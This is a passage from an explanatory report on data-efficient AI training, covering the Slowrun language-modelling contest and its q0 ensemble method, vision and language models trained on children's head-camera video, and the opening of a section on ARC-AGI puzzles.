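A data efficiency of 10x means that an ordinary baseline would need ten times as much distinct text, in this case a billion tokens, to reach the same validation loss. The baseline is nanochat, an open-source recipe for training small language models. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, the Q Labs paper with the best Slowrun result, list the lowest loss that nanochat models of three sizes reach with each amount of text:

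| Training text | Nanochat's best loss |
|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 4.73 |
| 200 million | 3.88 |
| 400 million | 3.37 |
| 800 million | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 3.05 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.00 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.97 |
| 2 billion | 2.89 |

To score an entry, they find the number of tokens at which this curve reaches the entry's loss, drawing straight lines between the points, and divide that number by 100 million. The best version of q0 reached a loss of 2.987. Nanochat would need 1.287 billion tokens to match it, so the score is 12.9x.

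The curve is nearly flat at this end, so lowering the loss by just 0.01 adds about 0.6x to the multiple. At the other end, nanochat does poorly with only 100 million tokens, and ordinary training can beat it. Q Labs' 1.8-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.80 after one ordinary pass over the text, which is 2.3x. Four ordinary passes lowered the loss to 3.365, or 4.0x. The remaining factor of 3.2 came from hundreds of further passes and the methods that made them useful.

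### The Stanford study behind the contest

Q Labs based its first entry on *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The Stanford team noted that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. They therefore fixed the data at 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited computation.

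The standard recipe soon led to overfitting, where a model memorizes details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere. Beyond a certain point, more passes over the data or more parameters raised the validation loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much stronger regularization, which discourages memorizing, fixed this. The team used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step so that only patterns the text keeps reinforcing survive. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the standard recipe.

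Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, did better still. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text. As the number of 300-million-parameter models grows, the fitted loss approaches 3.34, which is lower than the limit for a single model of infinite size. Training each model for longer with less weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Each model then overfits more, but apparently in its own way, so averaging cancels much of the resulting error. The limit falls to 3.17 when both the number of models and their size go to infinity.

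The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach 3.17. That figure depends on two extrapolations, one built on the other, to an infinite number of infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. These multiples are not comparable with Slowrun's, because the Stanford baseline could already repeat its text as often as was useful.

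Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a new model is trained on the output of an existing one. They trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models of the same size. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of the size. Unlike the model that generated TinyStories, the eight models were trained on the same 200 million tokens as the new model, so this is a real gain in data efficiency.

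Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, help explain why averaging works and where it stops. In their experiments with 10 to 100 million tokens, single models reached their lowest validation loss after 9 to 14 passes and then got worse. Four models beat one model of twice the width by 0.16, for the same computation. In a simplified mathematical model of such training, they write the error of an ensemble of M models as

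error = shared + (single − shared)/M

where "single" is the error of one model and "shared" is the part that the models have in common. Averaging reduces only the part that differs between models. All of them train on the same text, so any mistake that this text leads every model to make remains, however large the ensemble. Going below that floor takes more data or a different learner.

### Slowrun's records

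Q Labs initially rated its opening entry at 2.4x. On the curve from the q0 paper, the same loss corresponds to 3.9x, so the initial rating evidently used a stronger baseline. The table below converts all records to the newer curve and gives chip time in H100-hours.

| Entry | Date (2026) | Loss | H100-hours | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited track** | | | | |
| One model of 2.7 billion parameters | 26 February | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9x |
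| Eight such models, averaged | 27 February | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2x |
| Each model also learns from the one before | 7 March | 3.126 | 128 | 8.0x |
| Larger models, more repeated layers | 19 March | 3.045 | 700 | 10.1x |
| Twenty models | 31 March | 3.024 | 1,470 | 11.0x |
| Still more models, new training objective | 23 April | 3.001 | 2,180 | 12.1x |
| q0, 960 epochs | later in the year | 2.987 | no figure | 12.9x |
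| **Best in the shorter tracks** | | | | |
| 15 minutes | 24 April | 3.332 | 2 | 4.4x |
| One hour | 26 April | 3.195 | 8 | 6.1x |
| Two hours | 4 May | 3.144 | 16 | 7.5x |

Within a day, averaging eight models raised the score from 3.9x to 5.2x. Over the next week, outside contributors and Q Labs staff refined the transformer and trained each model for longer. The score jumped to 8.0x when each new model learned from its predecessor's predictions as well as from the text.

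Q Labs announced the 10x result in a post also titled *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). The entry was an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total. Halfway through training, each model began passing text through ten of its thirty layers several times. BabyLM teams tried the same kind of looping in 2026.

The q0 result appears to be the best published so far. All of this work has been cheap by the standards of AI research. At the rate Q Labs gives for its first entry (about $12 for 47 minutes on eight chips), the April record would have cost around $4,000.

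### How q0 works

Training twenty models from scratch wastes computation, because each has to learn basic English before it can help the ensemble. Mandal and colleagues instead use a three-part method to get many models from a few training runs.

Training follows a cyclic schedule, with each cycle lasting two epochs. A cycle starts with a high learning rate, so each update changes the parameters a lot and the model moves away from its previous solution. The learning rate then falls to 8% of its peak, and the model settles into a new solution. Weight decay rises as the learning rate falls. At the end of each cycle, the program saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot, and adds a little random noise to the parameters before starting the next one. In the main experiment, two runs of 64 cycles each produced 128 snapshots over a total of 256 epochs. The larger experiment used five runs of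 96 cycles each, producing 480 snapshots over 960 epochs.

**Chain distillation.** After the first eight cycles, each new snapshot also learns from the one before it. Suppose the training text continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat". Ordinary training only rewards a higher probability for "mat". The previous snapshot might give 40% to "mat", 20% to "floor" and almost nothing to "Tuesday", which also tells the model that "floor" would have been a reasonable guess. The training loss combines the two signals:

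loss = (1 − α) × (error on the actual next token) + α × T² × (distance from the previous snapshot's probabilities)

Here α is 0.45, so the two signals get similar weight. T is 1.2, which slightly flattens both sets of probabilities before they are compared and gives less likely words more influence. Without chain distillation, the loss after 256 epochs is 3.028 instead of 3.003, and data efficiency is 10.8x instead of 12.0x.

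**Learned weighting.** The third part determines how much each snapshot counts. Mandal and colleagues hold out about 132,000 tokens from training and choose weights that add up to one so that the weighted average of the snapshots' probabilities predicts this text as well as possible. To save computation when using the ensemble, they can keep only the snapshots with the largest weights. When they kept eight, only two were among the eight with the lowest individual losses. The other six were worse alone but compensated for other snapshots' mistakes.

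Eight separately trained models reached a loss of 3.048 with 256 epochs. The q0 method matched them with 56 epochs, or 67 when it also had to use eight models. But each q0 epoch takes more computation, because the previous snapshot also has to process the text and because q0's models loop their layers from the start of training, while the separate models do so only in the second half. Allowing for both, the saving in FLOP is probably closer to 2.5-fold than to the 4.6-fold saving in epochs.

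### What the saved data cost in computation

In the 960-epoch version of q0, a model with 1.8 billion parameters processes 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes about 10²¹ FLOP. Ten of the thirty layers run five times, so each token passes through 70 layers, which raises the total to about 2.4 × 10²¹. Computing the previous snapshot's predictions adds up to another third, for about 3 × 10²¹ in all. The April record took 2,180 H100-hours, which at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second is also about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

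The nanochat model that q0 matches was trained on a single pass over 1.29 billion tokens. If it has a billion parameters, its training takes 6 × 10⁹ × 1.29 × 10⁹, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. So q0 used around 400 times as much computation to match it with about a thirteenth of the data, which makes q0 far less compute-efficient than nanochat.

The first savings in data take much less computation than the later ones. The two-hour record used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly five times as much as the nanochat run it matches, and reduced the data needed by a factor of 7.5. Increasing that factor to 12.9 took more than 100 times as much computation.

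Even so, q0 used under 1% of the computation estimated for a twelve-year childhood. It used about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP for each distinct token of text, 100 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro in pretraining and a hundredth as much as a child's brain. If people learn from little language partly by doing a lot of computation on each sentence, Slowrun has moved somewhat closer to human learning. But its loss still only matches that of a small model trained on 1.3 billion tokens.

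### What an infinitely large model would save

Slowrun's entrants use models far larger than usual for so little text. The Chinchilla formula introduced earlier, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ for N parameters and D tokens, gives an estimate of how much data the larger model size alone could save. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the original constants in 2022. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the paper's plots, found that those constants did not fit the data well, and calculated new ones.

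| | E | A | B | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5x |
| Corrected fit | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1x |

The last column refines the earlier rough estimate of ten, which treated the parameter term and the data term as about equal. For a fixed budget of 6ND FLOP, the loss is lowest when the parameter term is β/α times the data term. Without the parameter term, the data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α at the same loss, so the developer can divide the data by (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

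The constants A, B and E drop out, so the factor is the same for every budget. With the corrected fit, it is 2.05 raised to the power 2.73, or about 7. It would be larger for a small model trained on far more text than is balanced for its size, because such a model is limited more by its size. But for a model of balanced size, extra parameters can reduce the text needed by at most this factor, which is far less than the 250,000-fold difference between DeepSeek's training text and a child's.

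The best Slowrun entries exceed this limit because the formula covers only a single model trained once on each token. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to repeated text and ensembles. With U distinct tokens and R epochs, the data term becomes B/(UR)ᵝ. The extended formula adds a penalty for overfitting, taken from earlier work, that is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the model relative to the text. It also subtracts a term for the benefit of averaging M models, which grows with M toward a ceiling.

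Under earlier versions of such formulas, the best achievable loss on 100 million tokens fell to 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose as the budget grew. The recipes behind those formulas used the same weight decay for every model. Baron and colleagues found that weight decay should increase with both model size and repetition, by nearly 60% for each doubling of the number of epochs. With this change and ensembles, their loss kept falling with more computation, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to just under 3.20 at 10²⁰.

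In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) estimate that people are a million times more data-efficient than AI, and they suspect that model size is an important part of the explanation. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, a person has about 500,000 parameters for every token of language heard, whereas Chinchilla's recipe has one parameter for every 20 tokens. For a training set of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP, their formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's.

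That is a very long extrapolation. The experiments behind the formula used at most 400 million distinct tokens and models of up to 398 million parameters, and 10²⁹ FLOP is about 100 times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with synapses is also weak evidence that size is what matters, because brains differ from transformers in many other ways. The formula does capture that a larger model helps more when strong regularization keeps it from memorizing. Kim and colleagues found the same on 200 million tokens, where the excess loss fell almost in proportion to 1/N, much faster than in Chinchilla's fit.

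### Whether a lower loss carries over to tasks

Validation loss matters only if it reflects what a model can do. Mandal and colleagues tested q0 on three multiple-choice benchmarks without giving it any examples. ARC-Easy has grade-school science questions, SciQ has science exam questions, and PIQA tests physical common sense, such as which of two ways to do a household job would work.

| | Guessing | Nanochat, 100 million tokens | q0, 100 million tokens | Data efficiency of q0 |
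|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 30% | 49% | 13.2x |
| PIQA | 50% | 56% | 68% | 14.7x |
| SciQ | 25% | 30% | 81% | 19.9x |
| Average | 33% | 39% | 66% | 16.0x |

They calculate data efficiency as before, but with accuracy in place of loss. The average of 16.0x is higher than the 12.9x for loss, but the difference is within the noise. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. For the average, one standard error either way gives a range of roughly 13.5x to 18x. The nanochat curve is also uneven, with average accuracy dipping slightly between 1 billion and 1.2 billion tokens. The gain in loss therefore appears to carry over to these tasks roughly in full.

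Entrants keep choosing whatever does best on the same validation text, so part of the progress could be adaptation to that text. Slowrun's developers accepted this point on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, but said that each choice extracts only a tiny amount of information from the validation set and that they would eventually switch to other text. The higher scores on science questions are also some reassurance, because adaptation to one sample of web pages would be unlikely to raise them this much.

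Kim and colleagues chose their methods on validation loss alone and ran the same three benchmarks only at the end. Their best ensemble beat their best unregularized model by 9% on average. They also further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model that Meta had already pretrained, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. The team counts this as a 17.5x gain. Some of that gain came from better settings, since smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The result is also weak evidence about learning from scratch, because the models started with Meta's pretraining.

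A lower loss does not help every task equally, so a recipe tuned for the lowest loss may not be the best for every ability. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, the BabyLM study mentioned earlier, the best model size depended on the test. Grammar scores on BLiMP leveled off at fairly small sizes, while scores on COMPS, which tests knowledge such as which properties an animal has, kept rising with model size across much of the range. The study suggests that COMPS depends more on memorized facts, which larger models have more room to store.

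All three of q0's tests are also fairly easy, and none measures in-context learning, the ability that BabyLM models most clearly lack. Each run in the larger q0 experiment processed about 19 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is several times the number after which induction heads appeared in earlier research. Testing whether a Slowrun model can learn from its prompt would take little compute and would show whether repeated text can substitute for fresh text in developing this ability.

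### Other kinds of data and other ways to learn

The same approach works outside language. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied snapshots, looped layers and chain distillation to written descriptions of molecules, DNA and crystals. To match their results, the usual recipe in each field would need up to 56 times as much distinct data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. These multiples are measured against different baselines from Slowrun's. When the team removed one part at a time from the molecule model, they found that snapshots and looping mattered most. Looping became more useful as the dataset grew, while chain distillation helped most when data were scarcest.

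This makes it unlikely that Slowrun's gains depend on some quirk of web text. They come from general ways to get more out of a transformer by repeating data without memorizing it. Most of the ingredients, including averaging, weight decay and distillation, are older than large language models. Slowrun allows other kinds of learners, but its listed records come from transformers trained in the usual way with backpropagation, which works backward through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error.

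Q Labs now runs a separate contest for training language models without backpropagation, which it describes in *Noise* (2026). Q Labs' starting entry, Dust, adds random noise to the signals inside a transformer and adjusts the parameters based on which changes improve the predictions. Dust learns as well as backpropagation with a simple optimizer, but backpropagation still works better with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models.

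## Vision models trained on video from children's head cameras

In the contests described so far, models train on text, except in BabyLM's image track. Children also learn from what they see, and developmental psychologists have recorded some of it with small cameras on infants' heads. Researchers train vision models on these recordings to test how much current methods can learn from a child's view instead of millions of photographs from the web. In 2024, such models performed well below those trained on photographs. In 2026, a new model matched specialist systems on some tests of basic perception, but models still learn hardly any language from the recordings.

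### The recordings

Most studies use one of two collections. The older one, SAYCam, follows three children known as Sam, Alice and Asa. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) report in *SAYCam* that the children wore a camera for about two hours a week, starting at six to eight months old and ending at between two and two and a half years. All three were only children at the time, and their mothers were all psychologists.

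*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger collection of sharper video, with 868 hours from 31 families, filmed with a GoPro camera on a child's safety helmet. The camera's tall field of view captures adults' faces as well as whatever the child is holding, and its sensors record head movement. These families are not typical either, since 24 of the 31 include a parent with a graduate degree. The BabyView Project is still collecting video.

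| Recordings | Children | Hours | Share of waking time at the ages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam, all | 3 | about 500 | about 2% per child |
| SAYCam, Sam's clips with transcribed speech | 1 | 61 | 1% |
| BabyView, all | from 31 families | 868 | about 0.3% per family |
| BabyView, one child | 1 | 132 | 2% |

The shares assume about twelve waking hours a day, so all of BabyView amounts to ten weeks of visual experience, or 1.6% of the waking hours in a twelve-year childhood. With so little video to train on, a model's success is more impressive, but its failure is harder to interpret because it might only need more video.

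### Words and objects in 2024

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested whether a simple model could link words to objects using only Sam's recordings. They used 61 hours of video, which yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

The model CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning) has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar if they did not. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the list for the word ends up similar to the lists for pictures of balls.

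In the main test, CVCL chose which of four frames showed a given object. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 everyday words, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on randomly shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so CVCL had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, a model of the same type trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%.

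CVCL's score on test frames from Sam's recordings makes it look closer to CLIP than it is, because those frames resemble CVCL's training data much more than CLIP's. On pictures of single objects on a white background, CVCL scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. CVCL had mostly learned what things looked like in Sam's surroundings. Vong and Lake later extended the approach to all three SAYCam children in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (2025).

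Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained on the video alone, without language. Their best method, DINO, uses no labels and trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recolored copies of the same image. For most of their nine tests, they then froze the network and trained one extra layer on labeled examples, for instance to name the object in a photograph.

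They compared the results with those of the same network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs. With 194 hours of Sam's video, the network reached 70% of the ImageNet model's score on average. It reached about 65% with the other two children's video and 19% with no training.

A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, or 128,000 photographs, also reached 70%. Sam's video contains 3.5 million frames at the five frames per second that Orhan and Lake used, so their method needed about 27 frames of a child's video to match one photograph. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, and one child's surroundings contain far fewer kinds of things than the web does. The head-camera models also gave more weight to backgrounds and less to objects.

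### The Zero-shot World Model

By 2026, the question was whether a better training method could get more out of the same kind of video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, present the best evidence so far that it can. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) is a transformer that learns to predict video frames:

1. The training program takes two frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart and divides each into 1,024 small squares, called patches.
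2. The network receives the whole first frame but only 10% of the patches from the second, chosen at random.
3. The network predicts the rest of the second frame, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual pixels.

The task resembles BERT's, in which a network fills in hidden words, but here the network sees almost all of one frame and only a few patches of a second, which it has to fill in. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network needs the patches from the second only to work out how the camera and the objects have moved. Showing ten patches (1% of the frame) reduces the prediction error by 65% compared with showing none, and showing 10% reduces it by 90%.

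Once the network is trained, the researchers get answers from it "zero-shot", meaning without giving it any labeled examples. They make a small change to the input, run the network again and compare the two predictions, using a different change for each kind of question.

**Motion.** To find where a point went between two frames, the program adds a small white dot at that point in the first frame. The network predicts the second frame with and without the dot. In the prediction with the dot, the dot moves with whatever is under it, so the point's new position is where the two predictions differ most.

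To judge which of two points is farther away, the program compares the left and right images from a stereo camera instead of images from two moments. It finds how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearer points shift more, as they do between a person's two eyes.

**Object boundaries.** To find the outline of a cup on a table, the program moves one patch of the cup to a new position in the second frame and keeps the corners of the picture unchanged to indicate that the camera is still. The network predicts that the whole cup has moved, because the parts of an object usually move together in the training videos. The program then counts the pixels that moved with the patch as the object. It repeats this in eight directions and combines the results.

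**Simple physics.** The program shows the network where a hand will be in the second frame, along with some unchanged background, and the network predicts what happens to the objects. For example, if the hand pulls away a support, the object on top should fall.

### How ZWM scored

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on BabyView in two sizes, with 170 million and 1 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained two well-known vision methods, DINOv3 and V-JEPA2, on the same data. DINOv3 is a successor to the method Orhan and Lake used. V-JEPA2 predicts hidden parts of a video as abstract features instead of pixels.

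| System | Motion: points located | Depth: pairs ordered correctly | Boundaries: overlap with the true object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, 170 million parameters, BabyView | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| ZWM, 1 billion parameters, BabyView | 65.0% | 89.3% | 0.500 |
| DINOv3, BabyView | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.484 |
| V-JEPA2, BabyView | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.373 |
| Best specialist trained on labels | 62.5% (DPFlow) | 100% (FoundationStereo) | 0.622 (SAM2) |
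| ZWM, 1 billion parameters, 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0% | 96.1% | 0.610 |

The most impressive result is on motion, where the larger ZWM beat DPFlow, a system trained on labeled examples of motion, when both received the same two frames. Working from two frames is harder than what some specialist systems are designed for. CoTracker3, which normally follows points through a whole clip, scored 74.5% with the full video but 58.0% with two frames.

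The depth result is weaker than it looks. The figures appear to rest on 103 examples, so each example changes a score by about one percentage point. ZWM used both stereo images, whereas people scored 84.5% with only one. FoundationStereo, the only specialist model in the comparison that also used both images, made no mistakes.

ZWM's lead over DINOv3 on object boundaries depends on image size. The table gives scores for images 256 pixels wide. At 512 pixels, DINOv3 trained on BabyView scored 0.519, slightly above ZWM at its usual 256. The larger images gave DINOv3 four times as many pixels as ZWM had, but also let it divide the picture as finely as ZWM does.

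Aw and colleagues built the physics test themselves from 100 pairs of photographs showing a hand and one or two objects. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, which is a lenient standard. The larger ZWM scored 95% or 99%, depending on how the researchers measured closeness. The released V-JEPA2, trained on far more video, scored 96%, but the version trained on BabyView scored 37%.

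None of these tests requires a model to name objects, as most of Orhan and Lake's did, so they don't show whether ZWM closes the gap Orhan and Lake found. The scores may also understate what DINOv3 and V-JEPA2 learned. Researchers normally test these models by adding a layer trained on labels, but here the team matched similar patches instead. With an added layer, the V-JEPA2 trained on BabyView sorted 53% of ImageNet photographs into the correct one of 1,000 categories.

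### Where the gains come from

Both the training exercise and the method of getting answers contribute to the smaller model's scores. When Aw and colleagues hid 90% of both frames during training, its depth score fell from 94.2% to 71.8%. When they kept the original training but got answers by matching similar patches, as they had for the rival models, its motion score fell from 61.6% to 52.6%.

The researchers wrote the procedure for each task by hand. ZWM learned how things move, but not that shifting a patch reveals an object's edges. Aw and colleagues compare the procedures to a prompt that gives a language model instructions but no examples. They also suggest that evolution could have built similar procedures into the brain. A few short programs are a much smaller head start than thousands of labeled images, but a person has to write a new one for each new kind of question, so ZWM is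 less flexible than a language model that takes instructions in plain words.

ZWM needs little variety in its training video. Trained on 132 hours from one child, it did about as well on most tests as with all of BabyView. It also did well when trained on that child's clips in a single pass, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes to a day. Still, the last row of the table shows that larger and more varied data help considerably with motion and object boundaries.

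The researchers also checked how well the networks' internal activity predicts responses in the visual cortex of people and monkeys. A score of 1 is roughly the highest that noise in the brain recordings allows. For higher visual areas, switching from standard training video to BabyView lowered V-JEPA2's score by 10.4% and ZWM's by about 2%. Because V-JEPA2 started higher, the two ended up close, at 0.96 for V-JEPA2 and between 0.97 and 1.01 for ZWM.

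Training the larger ZWM took 1,536 H100-hours, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at the rate assumed earlier, which is close to what the largest q0 experiment in Slowrun used. By the earlier rough estimate, a child's brain would use about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP over 868 hours, so the larger ZWM and the brain may use similar amounts of computation per hour of experience. The smaller ZWM did nearly as well with about a quarter of the computation. ZWM is therefore mainly an advance in data efficiency, and there is no sign yet that it learns with far less computation than a brain.

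ZWM's abilities are far too narrow for it to count as a rival paradigm. It also learns the way much of today's AI does, as a transformer trained with backpropagation to fill in hidden data. But it shows that changing the training task can make ordinary video from a child's day far more useful, at least for learning how things move.

Aw and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. ZWM learns no names or categories. When several outcomes are possible, it predicts a blurry average of them. It handles only two frames at a time, so it can't keep track of a toy that disappears behind a sofa. The physics test leaves out such cases. In a preliminary test with 12 scenes, its predictions did depend on which object looked heavier, but the researchers did not measure the effect precisely.

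### Learning in order, once (BabyCL)

CVCL went through Sam's recordings up to 400 times in shuffled order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that models trained this way provide no insight into how children learn. In response, *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BabyCL, which receives Sam's video once, in chronological order.

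A plain single pass through the video works badly because neighboring frames are so similar and the network overwrites what it learned earlier. BabyCL therefore divides the video into scenes of about three minutes and stores some of the material. A short-term store holds the latest 10% of the stream, and a long-term store holds a random sample of older material, up to 50% of the stream. Each time new scenes arrive, BabyCL trains on a mixture of new and stored material. Like CVCL, it learns to match frames with utterances, but it also learns to recognize altered copies of a frame and to tell which scene a frame belongs to.

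When choosing among four pictures, a model trained in a plain single pass scored 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding replay of stored material raised the score to 36.4%, and BabyCL reached 43.4% with a similar number of training steps. CVCL scored 57.3% when the team retrained it with 400 shuffled passes. BabyCL came closer to CVCL on a test of matching pictures with two-word phrases such as "wash cup", scoring 61.0% to CVCL's 63.1%. Guessing would score 50% on that test.

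BabyCL's performance depends heavily on the size of its memory. When Jiang and colleagues cut its video stores to a fifth of their usual size, BabyCL's lead over plain replay fell from 7.5 percentage points to one. People remember past events, but they probably don't keep an exact copy of more than half of everything they have seen. The result shows that a model can learn some words without hundreds of shuffled passes, though considerably less accurately.

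Training on clips in order reduced ZWM's performance much less. One likely reason is that matching words with pictures works best when each batch contains many different things to tell apart, whereas ZWM only has to predict one frame from another in the same clip.

### Language from BabyView (EgoBabyVLM)

EgoBabyVLM is an open challenge that Meta launched in May 2026 to test whether models can learn language from video from children's head cameras. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) requires entrants to train only on BabyView, and no part of the model may start from a network trained on other data.

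The main test, Machine-DevBench, has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Guessing scores 50%. The test uses words from each model's own training text, so a model does not fail merely because a word was not in that text.

The team trained two standard model designs, CLIP+ and LLaVA, on four datasets of roughly the same size. CLIP+ learns to match pictures with text, much as CVCL does, while LLaVA generates text from a picture.

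| Training data | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Released models trained on web-scale data scored between 79% and 93%, so the baselines trained on BabyView learned almost nothing that this test measures.

Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what people say around a child and what the child sees. A parent might talk about lunch while the child looks at a toy. They measured this by having a model trained on web data rate how well each utterance fits the picture at that moment, then comparing the ratings with those for random pairings. A score of 0 means the real pairs fit no better than random ones, and 1 means the ratings separate the two completely. BabyView scored 0.012, instructional videos 0.193 and captioned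 photographs 0.916. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examined the same problem in 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 BabyView children.

Another experiment supports this explanation but suggests it is incomplete. The team shuffled captions in the photograph collection, and CLIP+ still scored 64.6% with half of them shuffled and 61.2% with three quarters. It fell to chance only when every caption was wrong. These models can therefore learn despite a lot of irrelevant speech if enough of the rest clearly describes the picture. BabyView may contain too few such moments, and its utterances, at about five words, are also only half as long as the captions.

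CVCL's 61.6% came from a test that used frames from the same recordings as its training, which may explain why it seems to conflict with these results. On unfamiliar pictures, CVCL scored about 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and CLIP+ scored about 7% of the way on the word questions in Machine-DevBench. Both models learned only a little that carried over to new pictures.

Training on pictures and speech together did not improve the models' language either. After this training, the score of CLIP+'s text network on tests of language alone fell from 72.4% to 71.4%, and LLaVA's fell from 58.8% to 54.6%. BabyView's results so far don't support the idea that people can learn language from so few words because they see the world.

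Lin and colleagues suggest that better models will need to use cues children use, such as where a speaker is looking or pointing. They may also need to connect speech with events that just happened or are about to happen. An entry that scored well under these rules would be stronger evidence of a new kind of learning than ZWM's results, because it would show that a model can learn meanings from the loosely connected sights and speech that children get.

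### What the recordings leave out

A camera records what a child sees but not what the child feels or intends. A child who wants to know what is behind a cup can pick it up, while a model can learn this only if the video shows it. Models still get some indirect benefit from the child's choices, because children turn toward things that interest them and hold objects up to look at them. Orhan and Lake point out that a model might learn more from the same amount of experience if it could choose that experience. A model could use data from BabyView's motion sensors to detect when the child's head moved, but the sensors don't record touch or effort.

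Low coverage is a particular problem for language. The English-speaking families in BabyView supplied about 1.3 million words of transcribed conversation, roughly an eighth of what BabyLM's smaller track allows. Longer recordings would probably help, but how much is unclear. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount of visual experience would be about 100 times what SAYCam contains.

The results also depend to different degrees on outside data. Orhan and Lake trained their networks only on children's video, but used labeled photographs to get most of their scores. Lin and colleagues transcribed BabyView with WhisperX, which relies on a speech recognizer trained on far more audio than any child hears, so their baselines received words already extracted from the sound. Jiang and colleagues describe BabyCL as trained from scratch, yet their appendix lists pretrained vision networks among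 the materials used. If BabyCL started from one of these, it had already trained on images before its single pass. ZWM is the clearest case of learning from a child's video alone, because its network trained only on BabyView, without labels or transcripts.

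## Cost per puzzle and very small networks on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Unlike BabyLM, Slowrun and the head-camera studies, the ARC-AGI benchmarks don't restrict what a model trains on. They test how well it solves puzzles it hasn't seen before. Large models now do well on the first two versions, for about what it would cost to pay a person to solve the puzzles. In 2025, a few networks tens of thousands of times smaller, trained on little besides the puzzles, also scored surprisingly well. These networks are the closest thing so far to a sign of progress from outside today's paradigm, although later tests traced most of their success to familiar techniques.

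### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet created the first set of puzzles in 2019 to accompany his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the more intelligent one started with less prior knowledge or needed less experience. Learning a skill also shows more intelligence when the tasks differ greatly from anything the system has met. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's newest, game-based version, still uses this definition.

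Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, and a test grid. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to the test grid. The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right in one of them.

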